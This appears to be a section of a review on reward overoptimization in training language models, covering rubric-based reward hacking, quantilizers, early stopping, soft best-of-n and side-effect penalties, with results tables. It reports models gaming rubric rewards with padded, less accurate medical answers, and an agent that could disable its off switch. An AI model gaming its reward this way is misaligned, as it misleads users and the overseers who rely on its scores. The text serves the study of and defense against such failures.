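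A more recent study asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the largest KL divergence the designer allows. K limits the gain because a model that stays close to its base can't be very selective. M limits it because the designer learns only about the answers in the comparisons, of which there are at most 2M. In their model, true scores are normally distributed, and the best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the predicted gain by only about 40 percent.

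They advise designers to set K near log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true score. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so these results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The larger proxies gave clearer support for the square root.

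The advice about K has been tested less. Aouad and colleagues chose among at most 8,192 answers per question, which corresponds to a K of about 8, but log M is 12.6 for their largest dataset. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one.

Both studies are indirect evidence about omission, because the proxy is trained to reproduce a single overall score and the damage comes from its errors in predicting that score. More comparisons make the proxy a better copy of the rater, but even a perfect copy would miss any quality the rater overlooks. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't capture the gap between raters' labels and what people actually want. Their results also show that measurement error can make quality rise and then fall, so that pattern isn't by itself a sign of omission.

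### Separating the two faults

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can tell them apart. A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria for a good answer, such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. During training, a judge model called the *verifier* decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In each of two fields, medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the answers.

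To find measurement error, the panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the verifier, focusing on criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A typical verifier mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion.

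To find omission, a panel of three models compared answers from the trained model and the base model, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent without it. A weak judge can't explain the reversal, because the same three models made both sets of judgments.

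The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated these ratings on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
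| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on avoiding problems slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

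Completeness and conciseness are substitutes here, since each added fact makes the answer longer. The loss of factual correctness is harder to interpret. Among the model's answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger share of false claims. The panel rated correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if each claim were as reliable as before. The panel was also told to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. A reader who wanted thorough coverage might have minded the longer answers less.

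The HealthBench results are milder, which Mahmoud and colleagues link to its more balanced rubrics. That balance may explain why judgments with and without the rubric agreed more often there. It can't explain the smaller drops in the table, because the panel made those ratings without a rubric and the model had the same training. The smaller drops more likely come from the questions. Answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 on the original questions.

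The four training runs give a rough idea of how much each fault matters. On a slightly different set of ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong verifier avoided more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Omission may account for much of the remaining loss, but probably not all of it, because the strong verifier also made mistakes.

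This is the most direct evidence so far that training on a rubric can harm what the rubric leaves out, but it has limits. The judges were all AI models, and the researchers checked them against human experts only on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall. They ran each setup only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also didn't retrain with changed rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' balance and the loss of quality is a correlation.

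Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked the parts of the rubric score during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on chat questions and sorted the criteria into groups such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising, but the conciseness score steadily fell. The rubric included conciseness but gave it little weight, and the model could score higher by adding material that met other criteria. This could happen even if the judge applied every criterion correctly. When Xia and colleagues gave each group of criteria equal influence, the model wrote shorter answers and kept more of its conciseness, which suggests that the weighting was at least partly responsible.

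Grouping the criteria required judgment, and other researchers might have grouped them differently. But the decline also appeared in the conciseness criteria alone, so it doesn't depend on the grouping. The decline didn't make the trained model worse overall than its base. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model compares chat answers, the base model scored 61.8. The model trained on the ordinary rubric score peaked at 70.8 and averaged 67.4 late in training, so it kept more than half of its peak improvement.

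## Does weaker optimization protect what is not measured?

A designer who can't fix a reward can still optimize it less. In the example with careful, ordinary and padded answers, the best KL penalty raised the average true value from 0.195 to about 0.52. But the KL divergence is an average, so it can be modest even when the probability of one rare answer changes a lot. At α = 2, the padded answer is already 23 times as likely as under the base model.

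### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits this change for every action separately. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes this agent, called a *quantilizer*. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action the distribution contains.

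Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut get probability zero, and those above it share out the freed probability in proportion, so each gets D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cut gets less. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If action a does harm c(a), which is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

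expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 thus does at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, even if the designer has no idea which actions are harmful. In the three-answer example, with the base model as the trusted distribution, the results are:

| q | Careful | Ordinary | Padded | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.195 |
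| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

At q = 0.2, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is about 1.6. A model trained with a KL penalty that had the same divergence would have a true value of only 0.02, because it would make the padded answer 150 times as likely as in the base model, while the quantilizer makes it five times as likely. However, the example is favorable to the quantilizer. Setting q to 0.2 works so well because a fifth of the base model's answers happen to be careful, and a designer might not know that fraction.

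The guarantee is also much better at limiting rare disasters than common neglect. Suppose half of a base model's answers are concise, and the wordy half scores higher on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never gives a concise answer. The guarantee permits this because wordy answers have only become twice as common.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the true objective as the proxy plus an unstated part, and shows that quantilization's guarantee holds only if the unstated part has an upper limit. Without that limit, most of the unstated value could lie in actions with low proxy scores, which the quantilizer discards. In that case, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

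Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned proxy reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. An agent that fully optimized the proxy did badly on all three. The car stayed on a hill, the robot fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than this agent on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied, so these early results give the theory little support.

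A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If a base model gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers, and that advice scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may give nothing else. MIRI acknowledges this and adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that each choice can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and these factors multiply. Ten choices in a row at q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. Carey avoided this by ranking whole episodes of play, which works only if people have recorded enough good episodes from start to finish.

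### Stopping early and choosing less sharply

Another option is to stop training before the true reward falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. They treat the proxy and the true reward as vectors and measure the angle between them, which is zero if both rank all policies the same way. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times the steepest gain possible. Past that point, more training would lower at least one of the possible true rewards within that angle of the proxy.

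The rule works well on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, where the proxy counts two of four equally valued attributes. The angle there is 45 degrees, and the rule stops the system exactly at its best point, where all four attributes equal 5 and the true value is 20. A more cautious designer who allows for 75 degrees would stop at a true value of 17.3, not far above the starting value of 16.

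Karwowski and colleagues tested a rule that stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward might fall. They ran simulations in small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But agents using the rule lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule can stop optimization while the actual true reward is still rising.

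The angle is hard to estimate when the measured reward omits a quality that matters. Karwowski and colleagues suggest asking experts to judge the true reward directly, but experts can overlook a quality too. If the designer's upper bound on the angle is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

Best-of-n sampling has a limit much like a quantilizer's, since no answer can become more than n times as likely as under the base model. *Soft best-of-n* weakens the optimization further. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·proxy), so the choice is nearly uniform when λ is small and nearly always the top-scoring answer when λ is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a hedge against answers that the proxy overrates, and gives a procedure for choosing the best setting.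 The procedure needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so someone has to measure the quality that the proxy misses at least once.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases, which would make the best setting easy to find. This can't hold for every true reward. If the three-answer example also includes a one-in-a-billion answer with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of 10, the average true value rises to about 0.5 as α grows, falls below −4 and then climbs toward 10. A single peak is a reasonable assumption only if the answers with the highest proxy scores are bad.

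*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that soft selection helps a little with a simulated robot arm. The arm proposed 75 short movements at a time, and a checking program predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to these predictions, so the flaw in the scores was measurement error.

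| Error in the predictions | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 percent. The gains from softening are small compared with the uncertainty in each completion rate, which is about three points. The table also shows a different value of λ for each kind of error. Khattar and colleagues call the method "a modest mitigation".

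### Penalizing side effects

A KL penalty limits how much an agent's behavior changes, but a small change in behavior can have large consequences. *Impact regularization* instead penalizes changes to the world. It is meant to protect values that the reward omits, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot did no harm when it had to keep the omitted attributes fixed.

One version is Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability*, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, and shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to reach it. The agent is penalized when its actions make states harder to reach than they would be in a baseline, such as the world in which it had done nothing. Breaking a vase is penalized because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

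Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes another version, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent several extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect from extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty. Breaking the vase reduces the reward available from every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can cover this damage without the designer having to mention vases.

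If the penalty counted only losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, the agent could disable its off switch without being penalized, because staying on makes it better able to pursue any goal. The baseline used to measure change can also create odd incentives. Turner describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If its baseline is the world in which it never acted, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem.

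In five small grid worlds, an ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three, while Turner's full method avoided it in all five. With λ above 1, however, one version of the agent never finished a task if finishing ended the episode, because that would remove its ability to pursue the extra goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. A single random extra goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with modestly lower performance.

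These penalties suit harms that close off options, such as breaking a vase or trapping a crate, but many qualities the reward omits can suffer without closing off options. A rude or long-winded answer, for example, leaves the reader able to do almost everything they could do before, so the penalty would be very small.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object that changing as little as possible is sometimes wrong. The robot may be carrying medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, so that breaking the vase would not matter. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will stop them from recovering. They conjecture that AI systems will need a human mover's ability to predict what the community would condemn, which no fixed penalty on change can replace.

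### A test on medical answers

The most detailed comparison of weaker optimization with other remedies is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, scoring each answer by adding up the points for the criteria it met in a rubric of about 30. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

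Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers had predicted this kind of failure by editing the base model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. They then tried several remedies, each with three training runs.

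| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Standard rubric reward | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| New weights for criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
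| Grouped criteria, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Grouped and rewritten criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Grouped and rewritten, β = 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |
| Grouped and rewritten, β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 3,300 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and subtracting points for needless tests didn't help either.

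The two smaller KL penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness almost as low as before. The largest restored most of the lost appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says it did so only by stopping learning, which is slightly too strong because the model kept about a third of its gain in coverage. Still, with the standard reward, no penalty let the model gain coverage without losing appropriateness. Training would have had to stop very early to avoid that loss, since in a repeat of the training appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The three-answer example had a range in which a moderate reward helped, but there seems to have been little or no such range for appropriateness.

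Changing how the criteria combine worked better. The researchers sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the rewritten version, each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8, with higher coverage than the standard reward. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points.

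With this grouping, the model gains little from easy additions until it gets the hard decision right. For example, if it meets two of a group's three criteria 90 and 20 percent of the time, and these successes are independent, then learning to meet the third earns on average only 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of the group's points.

The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can be read as complements, though the paper doesn't refer to Holmström and Milgrom. When criteria are summed, points for easy advice can replace points for the right decision. In a group, each criterion is worth more when the answer meets the others. This complementarity is in the reward, however, while in the 1991 model it is in the agent's cost of effort. Grouping doesn't make it easier to be both thorough and brief, and points from different groups still add up, so the model still gains by writing more. This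 may be why appropriateness stayed far below the base model's 54.1. The reading is also limited because giving partial credit within groups, or one score for the whole checklist, worked about as well as requiring every criterion to hold.

The standard reward also fails partly because it leaves out appropriateness. When the researchers added a criterion that rewarded the model for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the reader, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the standard reward and from 36.8 to 43.1 with grouping. The added criterion and grouping help almost independently, so they probably correct different faults. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it rewards nearly the same things that the physicians' criteria check.

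All of these scores come from a judge model, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another. A second judge found a much smaller fall in appropriateness under the standard reward, from 78.0 to 69.8, so the direction of the fall is more certain than its size. The rubric data was not itself the problem, since training the model to imitate high-scoring example answers instead raised appropriateness to 66.3.

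The damage also depended on the subject. On four general criteria, such as putting the main answer first and leaving out unhelpful material, the standard reward lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't fully explain the difference. The writing and science rubrics both gave almost no credit for merely naming an item, yet scores rose in writing and fell in science.

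### Adding the missing quality

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the reward but kept optimizing at full strength. They split each answer into sentences and measured *precision*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The new reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and rubric coverage R, 2PR/(P + R). An answer that meets every criterion but has a precision of 0.2 scores 0.33, whereas a simple average would give 0.6.

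They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, on medical questions. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model to its base in 3.1 percent of comparisons under the standard reward and 68.0 percent under the new one. Average length was 9,195 characters under the standard reward and 3,533 under the new one. Coverage fell only from 35.7 to 32.5, still well above the base model's 22.6.

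Ryu and colleagues also added necessity and correctness to the ordinary checklist, but this raised the preference rate to only 4.3 percent. Giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid raised it to 8.5 percent. A missing quality may therefore need a large share of the reward to have much effect. A simple average of precision and coverage raised precision slightly more than the new formula did, but coverage dropped to 26.2.

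This remedy requires the designer to know what is missing. Ryu and colleagues knew to reward necessity and correctness because Mahmoud and colleagues had already found that rubric training made answers longer and less accurate.
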